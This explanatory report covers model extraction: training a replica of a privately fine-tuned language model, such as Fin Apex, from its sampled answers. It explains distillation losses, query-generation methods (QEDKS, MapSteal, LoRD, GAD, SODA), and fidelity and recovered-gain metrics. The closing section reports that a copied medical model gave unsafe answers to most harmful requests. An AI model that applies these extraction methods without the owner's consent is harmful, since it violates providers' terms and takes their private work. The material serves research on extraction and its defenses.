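# Copying a specialised language model from its answers: what passes without the training data

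## Fine-tuned models and what an outsider can copy

A language model produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using the tokens so far to assign probabilities to what comes next, as Lambert explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026). Companies that want a model for one job usually start from a general model, called the base model. They fine-tune it into a specialised model by training it further on a smaller set of material that fits the job, often material that nobody else holds. The company then sells access to the specialised model and keeps the material to itself.

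But anyone with access to the model can collect its answers and, given enough of them, train a second model to answer in the same way. How much of what the first model learned from the private material passes to the second?

A useful example is Fin Apex, the model that writes the answers for Fin, an automated agent that handles customer-support questions by chat, email and phone. Intercom, a maker of help-desk software, launched the model in March 2026. In May the company renamed itself Fin and kept the name Intercom for the help-desk software, according to ITPro's *Salesforce buys Fin for $3.6bn*. Salesforce completed its purchase of the company on 10 September (Salesforce, 2026). The current version of the model is Apex 2.0, which the company describes as a stronger base model combined with new training data.

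Intercom built Apex by fine-tuning another developer's open-weight model, meaning one whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, anyone can download. Intercom would not tell VentureBeat which model it used, only that it has hundreds of billions of weights. The fine-tuning data is private. Doyle's *AI model training and fine-tuning*, a help page for Intercom's clients, lists what it contains: logs of conversations between Fin and the clients' own customers, details such as date and answer length, and the help articles that Fin retrieved at the time. Intercom excludes conversations with human support staff and, before training, removes whatever could identify a person or a client firm. It also excludes some clients altogether, among them trial accounts, firms with data hosted in the EU or Australia, firms that have signed a US health-privacy agreement, and anyone who has opted out.

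Until Apex arrived, Fin's answers came from outside laboratories' models, initially versions of OpenAI's GPT and later Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0, according to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex*. Other companies' models therefore probably wrote most of the answers in the logs behind Apex 1.0. Only Intercom had the customers' side of the conversations and the record of which ones ended with the problem solved. In the same post, its chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, wrote that even elite teams could not replicate the result without the company's proprietary evaluations, the tests it builds from that record. McCabe meant rivals who train their own model from scratch. A rival who trains on Apex's answers would be using those evaluations indirectly.

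### What training leaves in the weights

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer shows the model pairs of a prompt and a good answer, and adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable. Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers. *GRPO fine-tuning on Red Hat OpenShift AI* (Waters, 2026) describes a common version, group relative policy optimization. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a function supplied by the trainer gives each one a score, or reward. Training then makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. AI Engineer (2026) describes the familiar recipe as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and Fin lists both among its research group's methods. Intercom told VentureBeat that the reward for Apex came from whether the customer's issue was actually resolved.

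The distinction matters for copying because the two methods use private data differently. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the private text itself. Reinforcement learning from outcomes trains it on a score, and the wording it reinforces is the model's own. Supervised fine-tuning therefore probably leaves more of the data's actual text in the model, while reinforcement learning leaves habits. The difference is less sharp when the prompts used in reinforcement learning are themselves private conversations.

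Either kind of training can change all the weights or only a small addition to them. The usual way to train only an addition is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Corbitt's *Why RL Won* describes as adding small trainable matrices to a finished model. For example, one block of weights in the base model might be a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA freezes the grid and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096. Together these hold 131,072 numbers, one for every 128 in the grid. A file less than a hundredth the size of the base model can then hold everything the model learned from the private data.

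One reason to keep the base model's name secret may be to make the fine-tuned model harder to copy. A copier who knew the base model could download it and would have only the small difference made by fine-tuning left to learn. That is a plausible answer to VentureBeat, which asked what the secrecy protects if, as McCabe argues, base models are now interchangeable.

That difference can include style, such as how long the answers run, how they open and how they apologise. It can also include decision rules, such as when to ask a question back, refuse a refund or pass the customer to a human. VentureBeat's account of Apex is mostly about style and rules of this kind, including tone, judgement calls, and telling a solved problem from a customer who has merely stopped complaining. Developers often add facts in a separate step. *FEVO* (2025), a project on financial language models, used continued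 pre-training, which is further training on raw text from the field, to expand the model's financial knowledge. It then used supervised training to teach patterns of reasoning, and finally reinforcement learning to combine the knowledge with the reasoning.

Finally, a model can memorise individual training examples, meaning that it can reproduce them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* that average memorisation rates can look low while rare or oddly formatted text, such as phone numbers and email addresses, is much more exposed. A weaker leak is membership inference, which means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data, without getting the record itself.

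### What stays outside the weights

Much of what a customer gets from Fin comes from outside Apex. Fin's *AI engineered for precision, speed, and reliability* describes how the system handles a question. The system first rewrites the question to make it easier to search with. One model then searches the client's help articles, past resolved conversations and connected systems, and another ranks the results. Apex receives the best passages together with the client's policies and either writes an answer or decides that the question needs a human. A last step checks the answer before the customer gets it. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The system fetches the relevant text when the question arrives and puts it into the prompt, so the model doesn't have to contain it.

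Sher explains in *Intercom AI Products* that client firms provide the articles, the guidance on how Fin should behave and the procedures it should follow. When a client edits an article, the system processes the new version straight away, without retraining any model.

Suppose a shoe shop accepts returns for 30 days. A customer asks on day 20 whether she can return a pair, the system fetches the returns article, and Apex answers yes. The next week the shop cuts the period to 14 days and edits the article. Another customer asks the same question on day 20, and Apex answers no, although its weights haven't changed.

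A replica trained on Apex's answers can store outside knowledge as stale facts without learning how to use outside knowledge. The answers from the first week contain "30 days", so the replica may store 30 days as a fact, although that is now wrong for this shop and was never right for the shop next door. Apex learned to find the limit in the article, count the days and, if the answer is no, say so kindly and offer an exchange. The replica can learn this only if its training examples include the article. If they contain only questions and answers, it will most likely learn to state a number confidently without a source.

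Much therefore depends on how the outsider reaches the model. A person typing into a shop's support window gets the final answer but none of the articles, guidance or checks behind it. When Apex launched, that was the only access available. A week later, Intercom's *Never stop disrupting yourself; introducing the Fin API platform* announced a direct programming interface (an API), with contracts from $250,000 a year. Fin offers Apex there by itself or with the retrieval and ranking models. A buyer who takes Apex by itself supplies the articles and instructions, and so has both the input and the output of every exchange. This gives a much clearer view of how the weights behave, and the price keeps out casual copiers but not a funded competitor.

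### What an outsider sees, and what they may be after

The least an outsider can get is sampled responses, which are only the text of the answers. *SODA* (2026), a paper on training student models from text alone, treats this as the practical reality with proprietary models such as GPT-5 or Claude. Some interfaces also return probabilities, which the model computes from logits, the scores it gives to every possible next token. The fullest access would include the weights, which the owner of a closed model never hands out.

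Suppose that after "You can return these within" a model gives "14" a probability of 70%, "30" 20% and "7" 10%. Someone who can see the probabilities learns all three from one query, while someone who sees only sampled text gets one word, most often "14". Repeating the query a hundred times and counting the results would give the 70% to within about five points, but only for one word of one answer.

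Outsiders also want different things. Some want the behaviour, a model that does the same job, while others want the training data, the conversations themselves. An outsider might also try to recover the weights. Zhao and colleagues judge complete recovery impractical for models with billions of weights, though partial recovery is possible. They treat the theft of prompts, the hidden instructions that a firm writes for its model, as a separate category. Like the help articles, prompts are not part of the weights.

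The survey defines copying a model's behaviour and recovering its training data as very different tasks. To copy behaviour, an outsider sends the model a list of prompts, keeps the answers, and trains a new model to match them as closely as possible. To recover data, the outsider looks for prompts that make the model produce text close to a real training record, and a record counts as recovered when the similarity passes a set threshold. An outsider who copies the behaviour poorly could still recover some records. The two aims can overlap, though. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025), a paper on extracting fine-tuning data from a model, distinguishes recovering the original examples accurately from using whatever is extracted to train another model to comparable ability. For the latter purpose, the recovered examples needn't be exact.

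### Distillation, and how to judge a copy

Distillation is training one model on another's outputs. The model that supplies the outputs is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student, or the replica if it is meant to stand in for the teacher. In logit distillation the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, and in sequence distillation it learns from sampled text. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calls the text-only case "black-box" because the student's trainer has no access to the teacher's logits or weights.

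These techniques are legitimate in themselves, and developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Model extraction applies the same procedure, or another with the same aim, to a model whose owner has not agreed to it. Paying for access does not count as agreement. Intercom's *Additional Product Terms* forbid customers to use its AI products to develop competing models, to extract data from them or to try to discover their weights.

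Task accuracy measures how well a copy's answers match the correct answers, while fidelity measures how well they match the teacher's answers, right or wrong. The two scores can differ. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), an early treatment of the difference, explained that a thief wants accuracy, while someone studying a model in order to attack it wants fidelity.

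In a hypothetical test of 100 refund requests, the teacher makes the correct yes-or-no decision on 90. Its 10 mistakes all come from granting refunds on opened software, which the policy excludes. Replica A makes the same 10 mistakes and adds 2 of its own, so it has 88% accuracy and 98% fidelity. Replica B gets 6 of the software cases right, shares the teacher's other 4 mistakes, and gets 2 requests wrong that the teacher got right, so it has 94% accuracy and 92% fidelity. A is the better copy, even though B makes more correct decisions. The opened-software mistake is strong evidence of copying, since a model trained independently would have little reason to make it.

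Accuracy alone doesn't determine fidelity, even in a case this simple. If the teacher has accuracy *t* and the replica *s* on yes-or-no questions, fidelity can lie anywhere between *t* + *s* − 1 and 1 − |*t* − *s*|, which for replica B means between 84% and 96%. It is also unfair to expect 100% fidelity. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024), a paper on copying neural networks exactly, cites a study in which the copier had all of the original training data and settings, yet the replica reached at most 93.4%. Training involves chance, even in the order in which a graphics chip adds numbers, so two runs on the same data produce somewhat different models.

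The gap between accuracy and fidelity widens with free text, because two answers can agree in substance and differ in every sentence. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) gives examples from student models that solve school arithmetic problems. One student followed its teacher's reasoning step by step but worked out 28 × 4 as 56, so it copied faithfully and got the wrong answer. In another problem, the student reached the right answer by steps entirely different from the teacher's. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a benchmark of copying methods, found the same gap when comparing methods. Model Leeching, which keeps only the bare answer from each of the teacher's responses, ranked near the top for accuracy and last for fidelity. The method with the highest fidelity used complete responses for training and was not the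 most accurate.

All these scores also depend on which questions the copier asked. The query distribution is the mix of prompts sent to the teacher, and coverage is the share of the teacher's specialised behaviour that those prompts bring out. A copier who asks only about refunds won't learn how Apex handles a customer locked out of an account, even if the replica is faithful on refunds.

And a high score can flatter a replica that has learned very little. Suppose a base model resolves 60 of 100 support questions, the specialised model made from it 73, and a replica 70. The replica looks almost as good as the teacher. But the base could do 60 before anyone taught it anything, and a copier can start from a base just as good. The private data was worth 13 questions, and the replica got 10 of them, or 77%. This share is the recovered gain:

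recovered gain = (replica − base) / (teacher − base)

A fine-tuned model's improvement over its base is the closest measure of the private data's value, but nobody outside Intercom can work it out for Apex. Intercom gave VentureBeat resolution rates of 73.1% for Apex 1.0 and 71.1% for GPT-5.4, a rival model, but not the rate for Apex's base model or that model's name.

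## How a replica is trained from sampled answers

The benchmark in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* divides copying into four stages: choosing prompts, collecting the teacher's answers, training the student, and testing it on prompts it hasn't seen. The six methods it compares differ only in how they choose prompts and train the student.

Birch, Hackett and colleagues (2023), in *Model Leeching*, used this process to copy one skill of ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo: answering questions about a passage of text. They took their prompts from SQuAD, a public set of about 100,000 questions with passages and correct answers. A template told ChatGPT to return only the exact answer and the sentence it came from, in a fixed format, and to reply "UNSURE" when it couldn't answer. In 48 hours, and for $50, they collected 83,335 usable replies. The rest failed because of API errors or faulty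 replies. They then trained several small existing models on 76,130 of the prompt-reply pairs and kept 7,205 for testing.

As a control, each small model was also trained on SQuAD's own answers instead of ChatGPT's, and both versions were tested for how often they agreed with ChatGPT. The best copy gave exactly ChatGPT's answer 73% of the time. But the control versions, which had never seen a ChatGPT answer, were at most about 10% behind the matching copies. Two models that are good at a task will agree on most of the right answers, so only the gap between each copy and its control is evidence of copying.

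The method is the same with a specialised teacher. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, sent 48,000 instructions to Meditron-7B, a medical model, and collected 25,000 instruction-response pairs. They used the pairs to fine-tune LLaMA-3 8B, a general model, with LoRA.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two limits on a copier, the number of calls it can make to the teacher and the number of different prompts it has. The paper treats all work on the copier's own machines, including training, as free. Good prompts are expensive to produce in bulk, so a copier with plenty of money for calls may still have too few prompts.

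### Where the prompts come from

Public question sets are the easiest source. They are free and usually come with correct answers, so the copier can measure accuracy as well as fidelity. But they were written to test public knowledge, and exam questions don't look much like customer messages. To copy Apex, the copier would also have to write help articles and client instructions to go with each question.

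Another model can write the prompts instead. *Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents QEDKS, a method that needs no prior knowledge of the field. It starts with a few general prompts and picks out the specialist terms in the teacher's answers. For each term, such as "anaphylaxis", it then asks what the thing is, what kinds there are, what it does and what it is part of.

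To target the student's weaknesses, QEDKS then picks the question on which the student's own answer has the highest perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the student model. If the student's answer differs greatly from the teacher's, QEDKS asks the teacher to explain the mistake. If the teacher's answer covers several topics, it asks a follow-up question about each. It also periodically returns to the topic it has covered least.

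But a student's mistakes may be a poor guide to what it doesn't know. In *MapSteal*, Li, Zhang and Dong (2026) found that a student that had got 179 medical questions wrong answered 129 of them correctly after they were independently reworded. Their method therefore doesn't use the student until it has collected all the questions. Each time the teacher answers a question, the teacher also proposes further ones, moving for instance from the diagnosis of multiple sclerosis to its diagnosis during pregnancy. The method stops at 500 question-answer pairs, which it divides among the starting topics.

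With GPT-4.1 as the teacher, MapSteal had the highest average score in 12 of 18 comparisons across three student sizes and six medical and cybersecurity tests. Its margins over QEDKS were small. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the middle-sized student scored 56.6% before training, 61.0% after QEDKS and 62.3% after MapSteal. Li, Zhang and Dong state that they want useful training material, not complete coverage of a field or of the teacher's behaviour.

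Methods like these probably suit facts better than habits. A model can name diseases and then answer questions about them. The same approach seems less likely to reveal that a support model hands angry customers to a human after the second complaint, because nobody would think to ask about it. Questioning a specialised teacher may also become less productive over time. *Probing the Knowledge Boundary* (2026), a comparison of ways to explore what a model knows, found that specialised models started out more accurate than general ones but got worse quickly as the questioning went on. Repeatedly splitting a subject into smaller topics worked best.

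Real user traffic has the right mixture of subjects, moods and spelling mistakes. Chi and colleagues and *SODA* both use prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Those conversations are general, whereas someone copying Apex would want customer-support traffic with the articles attached. Rival help-desk companies with customers of their own are the most likely to have it.

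The October 2026 benchmark allows a rough comparison between prompts written during copying and prompts from a fixed pool. Plain sequence distillation takes its prompts from a pool of LMSYS conversations and 11 public question sets, while QEDKS generates its own. Both then train directly on the teacher's answers. With 1,000 queries each, QEDKS came slightly closer to the teacher's answers on open-ended prompts, but averaged 59.1% on six public tests, against 61.1% for plain distillation.

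That comparison favours the pool, because five of the six tests come from question sets that are also in it, although the particular questions differ. On the sixth, TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, QEDKS scored 33.9% against 31.8% for the pool. The difference is small and might be noise, but it fits the idea that a student does best on the kind of prompt it trained on.

### What the training loss rewards

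Plain sequence distillation is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. Let *p_T(y|x)* be the probability that the teacher gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *p_S(y|x)* the probability that the student gives it. Training adjusts the student's weights to make this average as small as possible:

loss = E[ −log p_S(y|x) ]

Here E means the expected value, with *x* drawn from the copier's prompts and *y* from the teacher's answers to *x*. The quantity −log p_S(y|x) is large when the student assigns the teacher's answer a low probability and zero when that probability is 1. Because a model writes one token at a time, this quantity is a sum with one term for each token of the answer. The trainer leaves the prompt's tokens out of the sum.

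To see what this does, add and subtract log p_T(y|x):

−log p_S(y|x) = −log p_T(y|x) + log [ p_T(y|x) / p_S(y|x) ]

Now average over the teacher's answers to a given prompt. The average of −log p_T is the teacher's entropy, written H, which measures how much its answers vary. The average of the other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from teacher to student, KL(p_T || p_S), which measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they are identical. So:

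loss = average over the copier's prompts of [ H(p_T) + KL(p_T || p_S) ]

In the earlier example of the returns period, the teacher gave "14" a probability of 70%, "30" 20% and "7" 10%. Its entropy on that word is about 0.80, using natural logarithms. A student that gives the same three answers 50%, 30% and 20% has a loss of about 0.89, so its divergence from the teacher is about 0.09. Training can remove the 0.09 but not the 0.80, because the entropy depends only on the teacher. A copier who sees only text can't easily separate the two parts of the loss.

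The loss is therefore lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly on the prompts that the copier sends, and no other prompts affect it. If all the prompts are about refunds, the loss is the same whether the student deals with locked accounts exactly as Apex does or makes up a phone number. What the student does with locked accounts will depend on its base model and on whatever carries over from refunds.

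Which prompts are useful for training also depends on what the copy is for. *Let Them Steal* (2026) distinguishes knowledge that improves a student on the tasks the copier cares about from knowledge that makes little or no difference to them. If the student's job is to answer medical questions, grammar is an example of the second kind. A copier can spend a large budget on prompts that draw out this second kind of knowledge and get a student that imitates the original faithfully but is no better at its job.

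*SODA* describes two other weaknesses of the plain loss. It uses only good examples, so the student never learns which of its own tendencies to drop. And during training the student always continues from the teacher's words, whereas in use it has to continue from its own. If it makes a mistake early in a long answer, it has to continue a text that the teacher would not have written, and errors can build up from there.

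### What sampled text leaves out

A copier with the teacher's probabilities could compute the divergence directly and train the student towards all three numbers at once. A sampled answer instead gives the student a target of 100% for one number and 0% for the others. Over many samples these targets average out to the right proportions, which is why the derivation above holds for sampled text. One sample per prompt, however, is not enough to convey the proportions for that prompt.

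The probabilities also contain information about answers the teacher didn't give, such as that "30" is a plausible alternative and "blue" isn't. Interfaces that return such probabilities were once common, but Libon and colleagues report that many providers have restricted them because of the risk of extraction.

Some services go further and always return the most likely continuation. The teacher in the example would then answer "14" every time, and a student trained on its answers would learn to give "14" with certainty. The copier would lose the 20% and 10% probabilities and any sign that the teacher was unsure.

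A copier who wants to match the service ordinary customers receive can train a replica on only the teacher's likeliest answers, if customers also get only those. The training data may even be cleaner, since the teacher's rarer mistakes don't appear in it. But if the replica samples its answers, they will vary less than answers sampled from the teacher, and the replica won't learn any habit that is always the teacher's second choice.

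### How many samples a pattern needs

Suppose the teacher offers an exchange before a refund in 70% of refund conversations, and the copier has 100 refund conversations. The standard error of an estimated rate is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the true rate and *n* is the number of samples. Here that is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 100, or about 4.6 percentage points, so the copier would usually see a rate between 61% and 79%. Quadrupling the samples to 400 halves the error, and reducing it to one percentage point takes 2,100 samples.

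For common habits, then, the rate is easier to learn than what produces it. A teacher that offers an exchange in 70% of conversations may choose at random each time, or it may offer one exactly when the item is unworn, which is also true 70% of the time. If the teacher follows the rule and the student learns only the rate, the student will offer exchanges to the wrong people. The two would agree on 58% of conversations (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), despite having the same overall rate. To learn the rule, the student needs examples of both worn and unworn items, with the item's condition visible in the prompt.

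Rare patterns raise a different problem, because the copier may never trigger them. If a random prompt from the copier's source triggers a pattern with probability *p*, then *N* independent prompts all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

Jahan and Sun collected 25,000 pairs. With that many prompts, a pattern triggered by 1 prompt in 10,000 has a probability of e^(−2.5), or about 8%, of never appearing, and one triggered by 1 prompt in 100,000 has a probability of e^(−0.25), or about 78%. For a 95% chance of seeing a pattern at least once, the copier needs about 3/*p* prompts, where *p* is the fraction of prompts that trigger it. That means 30,000 prompts in the first case and 300,000 in the second.

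A replica rarely learns a pattern from a single example. If a pattern appears in 1 in 10,000 prompts, the 25,000 prompts contain 2.5 examples on average, and the chance of getting ten or more is about 3 in 10,000. The copier probably won't notice that the replica hasn't learned the pattern, because a test of 1,000 new prompts from the same source would contain no examples of it 90% of the time, and the replica would get a good score.

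A copier with 25,000 calls could send 25,000 prompts once each, or 250 prompts 100 times each. With the repeated calls, it could estimate the teacher's rates on those 250 prompts to within a few percentage points. But it would miss the 1-in-10,000 pattern about 97.5% of the time, since only different prompts improve the odds of finding it.

In the formula, *p* depends on the copier's prompts, not on what the teacher's customers ask. A pattern that comes up in 1 of every 50 real support conversations may have a *p* of zero in a set of public questions, and the copier will then miss it however large *N* is. But a copier who suspects that a pattern exists can write prompts for it and raise *p* close to 1. The formula therefore describes the patterns the copier didn't think to ask about, which may include much of what a company learns from years of private conversations.

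A student can sometimes work out a rare behaviour from common ones, such as a polite refusal in a situation it has never seen, so the copy may show a pattern that the sampled answers missed. More queries don't reliably improve the rest of the copy. When the October 2026 benchmark raised the number of queries from 100 to 10,000, plain distillation's accuracy stayed about level, and its fidelity fell sharply at 10,000. QEDKS kept its fidelity but lost accuracy.

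### LoRD: learning from comparisons

*"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that plain distillation is the wrong kind of training for copying a modern language model. Developers usually finish such models with reinforcement learning from preferences, which raises the probability of a better answer relative to a worse one. Plain distillation raises the probability of one given text without directly comparing it with alternatives. The paper's method, LoRD, instead copies the model by comparing answers.

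The difficulty is that no human is there to say which answer is better, and the teacher's only contribution is one answer per prompt. LoRD gets its comparisons from the student's reaction to that answer:

1. The copier sends a prompt to the teacher once and keeps the answer.
2. The student writes two answers of its own to the same prompt.
3. After a round of training, the method checks how the student's probability for each of its two answers has changed. The one that has gained more counts as the better answer, on the reasoning that it lies in the direction of the teacher's.
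4. If the better answer is neither probable enough nor gaining enough, the teacher's answer takes its place. This happens mostly at the start, when the student's own attempts are poor.
5. Training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, and the cycle repeats with new answers from the improved student. The experiments ran for 512 rounds.

Suppose a customer wants a refund on opened software and the teacher politely refuses. The student's two attempts are "Sorry, we can't refund software once it's open" and "Your refund is on its way." Training the student on the teacher's refusal will probably make its own refusal more likely, even though the wording is different, and its promise of a refund less likely. LoRD then treats the student's refusal as the better answer and trains on the pair. *JudgeStealer* (2026), a paper on copying models' ability to grade answers, describes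 the teacher's answer in LoRD as a local guide, which is roughly what "locality" in LoRD's name refers to.

For each prompt, the loss before a final rescaling is

loss = log [ p_S(worse) / p_S(better) ] + clip( log [ p_S(worse) / p_S(teacher's) ] )

where "clip" means that the method limits the size of the second term. Without this term, the student would soon be rewarding itself for its own opinions, since the teacher's answer would drop out after the early rounds. When Liang and colleagues removed it, training failed to converge.

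An alternative method, showing the teacher both of the student's answers and asking which is better, did worse. The teacher can only pick the less bad of two poor answers, and the copier has to pay for a new call every time the student writes a new pair. The teacher was also biased towards the second answer, choosing the first in only 84 of 255 cases although the order was random.

The theoretical case for LoRD is partly that its loss, like preference training, aims to widen the gap in probability between good and bad answers. This describes the formulas fairly, but it doesn't prove that the student ends up closer to the teacher. Liang and colleagues add that all the methods, including plain distillation, would reach the teacher's distribution if their losses fell to zero. But plain distillation's loss can't fall below the teacher's entropy, so it can reach zero only if the teacher never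 varies its answer. Their proof for LoRD ends with a student that always gives the teacher's one recorded answer, a point they acknowledge training can't actually reach.

Liang and colleagues also argue that LoRD needs fewer queries than plain distillation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 2.5 billion possible two-token answers, and each further token multiplies that number by 50,000. They reason that the queries plain distillation would need to see all the possible answers to a prompt grow at the same rate, while LoRD needs only a constant number because the student explores the alternatives itself. In their test on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, LoRD reached its best score with about 87% fewer queries than plain distillation.

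The calculation overstates the advantage, because the student already knows the language and can generalise from a few examples without seeing every possible answer. LoRD still plausibly gets more out of each call, since one teacher answer can rank many pairs of student answers, whereas in plain distillation it is a single example. This saving applies only to answers. The number of possible prompts grows just as fast with length, and LoRD's formula keeps that factor. Liang and colleagues note that LoRD does not improve the choice of prompts. Like any other method, it misses rare patterns that the prompts don't elicit.

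Their measurements of the student's probabilities give the argument some support. On training prompts, the plainly distilled student diverged less from the teacher than the LoRD student did (0.029 against 0.051). On new prompts the two were about equal, at 0.032 and 0.033. The correlation between the student's and the teacher's rankings of the likeliest tokens fell less under LoRD, from 0.88 to 0.64, than under plain distillation, from 0.78 to 0.27. This fits their view that plain distillation memorises particular answers. They also describe the plain student's probabilities as sharper, but in their own table its entropy is higher, which means its probabilities are flatter.

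LoRD also needs a reasonably capable student, because the student learns from its own attempts. Students with fewer than a billion weights sometimes did worse under LoRD than under plain distillation.

### Methods since LoRD

Several later methods also use the student's own answers. Chi and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, train a second model, the discriminator, to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. The student gets a higher reward when the discriminator rates its answers as more like the teacher's, and the two models improve together. They call this generative adversarial distillation, or GAD, and report that it consistently beats plain distillation. Running it is demanding because the copier must train two models and keep them in balance.

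*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) observes that GAD's reward depends on which student answers the discriminator trains against. Its method therefore keeps the student's earlier answers to train the discriminator, but rewards only new ones.

*SODA* trains the student without the discriminator. The student first answers every prompt once, before any training. After a short warm-up on the teacher's answers, it learns to prefer the teacher's answer to its own original one. Those original answers require no extra calls to the teacher. On four small students, SODA matched or beat the best existing methods in 15 of 16 comparisons and trained ten times faster than GAD.

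The October 2026 benchmark compared these methods using Llama-3.3-70B as the teacher, Llama-3.1-8B as the student and 1,000 queries per method. Accuracy is the average over the six public tests. Fidelity measures how similar in meaning the student's answers are to the teacher's, and a higher score means they are closer.

| Method | What the student learns from | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
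| SODA | Teacher's answers, preferred to its own original ones | 61.12% | 0.338 |
| Plain sequence distillation | Teacher's answers | 61.10% | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching | Bare answers taken from the teacher's replies | 61.05% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | Teacher's answers to questions the method generates | 59.10% | 0.349 |
| LoRD | Comparisons of its own answers, guided by the teacher's | 57.41% | 0.289 |
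| GAD | Rewards from a discriminator | 55.80% | 0.148 |

SODA and QEDKS improved on LoRD in both columns, but so did plain distillation, which LoRD was meant to replace. SODA's lead over plain distillation is too small to be meaningful. GAD beat LoRD on three of the six tests, including school arithmetic, but did badly on the others, and its answers were very repetitive. GAD may need more than 1,000 prompts.

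The benchmark didn't test LoRD's main claim, which is about small query budgets, because it varied the number of queries only for four other methods. Liang and colleagues used fewer than 100 queries in their main experiments, so LoRD may still be the better choice when a copier has only a few dozen good prompts. The benchmark's teacher was a general chat model, so the results don't show how the methods would rank on a model like Apex, where the copier is trying to reproduce the small difference that private fine-tuning made.

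## How closely replicas match specialised models

Recovered gain is the share of the teacher's improvement over its base that the student also achieves. It is negative if the student became worse and above 100% if the student beats the teacher.

The figure is unreliable when the teacher is barely better than the base, because a small error in any of the scores can change the result greatly. It also assumes that teacher and student started from the same base model. Copiers often can't arrange that, since owners may keep the base's name secret. The gap between the copier's base and the teacher then includes differences unrelated to private data, such as the teacher's size.

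### What a sound test compares

Recovered gain also includes any improvement the student could have made without the teacher. For example, training a general model on public medical questions will probably improve its answers to medical questions, even without a teacher. To find out what the teacher's answers contributed, a tester needs to ask five models the same questions. The scores here extend the earlier invented example, in which the base scored 60, the replica 70 and the teacher 73.

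| Model | What its score shows | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched base | Where the student started | 60 |
| Student trained on public data only | What a copier could get without the teacher | 68 |
| Replica | What a copier gets from the teacher's answers | 70 |
| Student trained on the private data itself | What the data is worth to a model of the student's size | 72 |
| Teacher | What the owner sells | 73 |

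The replica's recovered gain is still 77%. But the public-data student gained 8 points without the teacher, so the teacher's answers were worth only 2 more. The private data would have been worth 4 more to the same student. By this stricter measure, the replica got half of what the private data had to offer:

(replica − public-data student) / (private-data student − public-data student)

The three students must be the same size and start from the same base. Otherwise the comparison also measures how good their bases were.

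How closely a replica seems to match the original also depends on the test questions. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that researchers usually judge a student by one main score and assume that the teacher's other abilities came with it, though nothing guarantees this. For an assistant in a high-risk field, Wang would also test whether the student recognises when it is unsure, when to decline and when to refer someone to an expert. A replica could match Apex's resolution rate and still hand the wrong customers to a human.

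### The Meditron copy

In December 2025, Jahan and Sun published the results of using LLaMA-3 8B to copy the medical model Meditron-7B. They took 48,000 prompts from four public collections of medical questions and turned off Meditron's randomness, so that it always gave the same answer to a given prompt. Training LLaMA on 25,000 of the prompt-answer pairs took 16 hours on a single graphics card. They put the cost at about $12, but don't make clear whether that includes the queries, which came to 27.83 million tokens.

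Jahan and Sun's measurements don't support their conclusions that the replica closely matched the original on harmless prompts and that medical reasoning passes reliably to a copy. They compared the models' answers using BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by meaning, and cosine similarity, which compares numerical summaries of whole answers. On both measures, a higher score means more similar answers.

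| Pair of models | BERTScore | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Replica and teacher | 0.416 | 0.348 |
| Untuned base and teacher | 0.495 | 0.320 |
| Replica and untuned base | 0.541 | 0.509 |

Training the replica on 25,000 of Meditron's answers closed 4% of the gap between the two models as measured by cosine similarity, but widened the gap by 16% as measured by BERTScore. The gap is the difference between the replica's similarity score and 1, a perfect match. On both measures, the replica was still more like its own base model than like Meditron.

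Jahan and Sun acknowledge most of this beside their table. In their discussion, they give 0.5411 and 0.5093 as the replica's similarity to the teacher, but in the table these are its similarity to the base. They also give the number of test prompts as 300 in one place and 1,000 in another.

Low similarity doesn't prove that the replica is bad at medicine, since two correct answers can use different words. A test of medical accuracy would help, but Jahan and Sun don't report one, even though several of their prompt collections come with answer keys. Without accuracy scores, nobody can calculate a recovered gain or tell whether Meditron, which dates from 2023, was better at medicine than the newer general model that Jahan and Sun trained to copy it.

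To test safety, they wrote 50 harmful medical requests and used LLaMA Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to judge the answers. The replica gave unsafe answers to 86% of the requests, Meditron to 66% and the untuned base to 46%. The replica and Meditron got different verdicts on exactly 10 requests, and the replica gave 10 more unsafe answers, so it must have answered unsafely every time Meditron did.

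On 5,000 more harmful requests, which another model wrote, the rates were 65% for the replica, 49% for its teacher, Meditron, and 48% for the untuned base, so the replica was clearly less safe than the other two. Jahan and Sun attribute this to the replica training only on answers to harmless questions and never seeing a refusal. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the replica lost a safety ability that Meditron had, since Meditron was no safer than the base.

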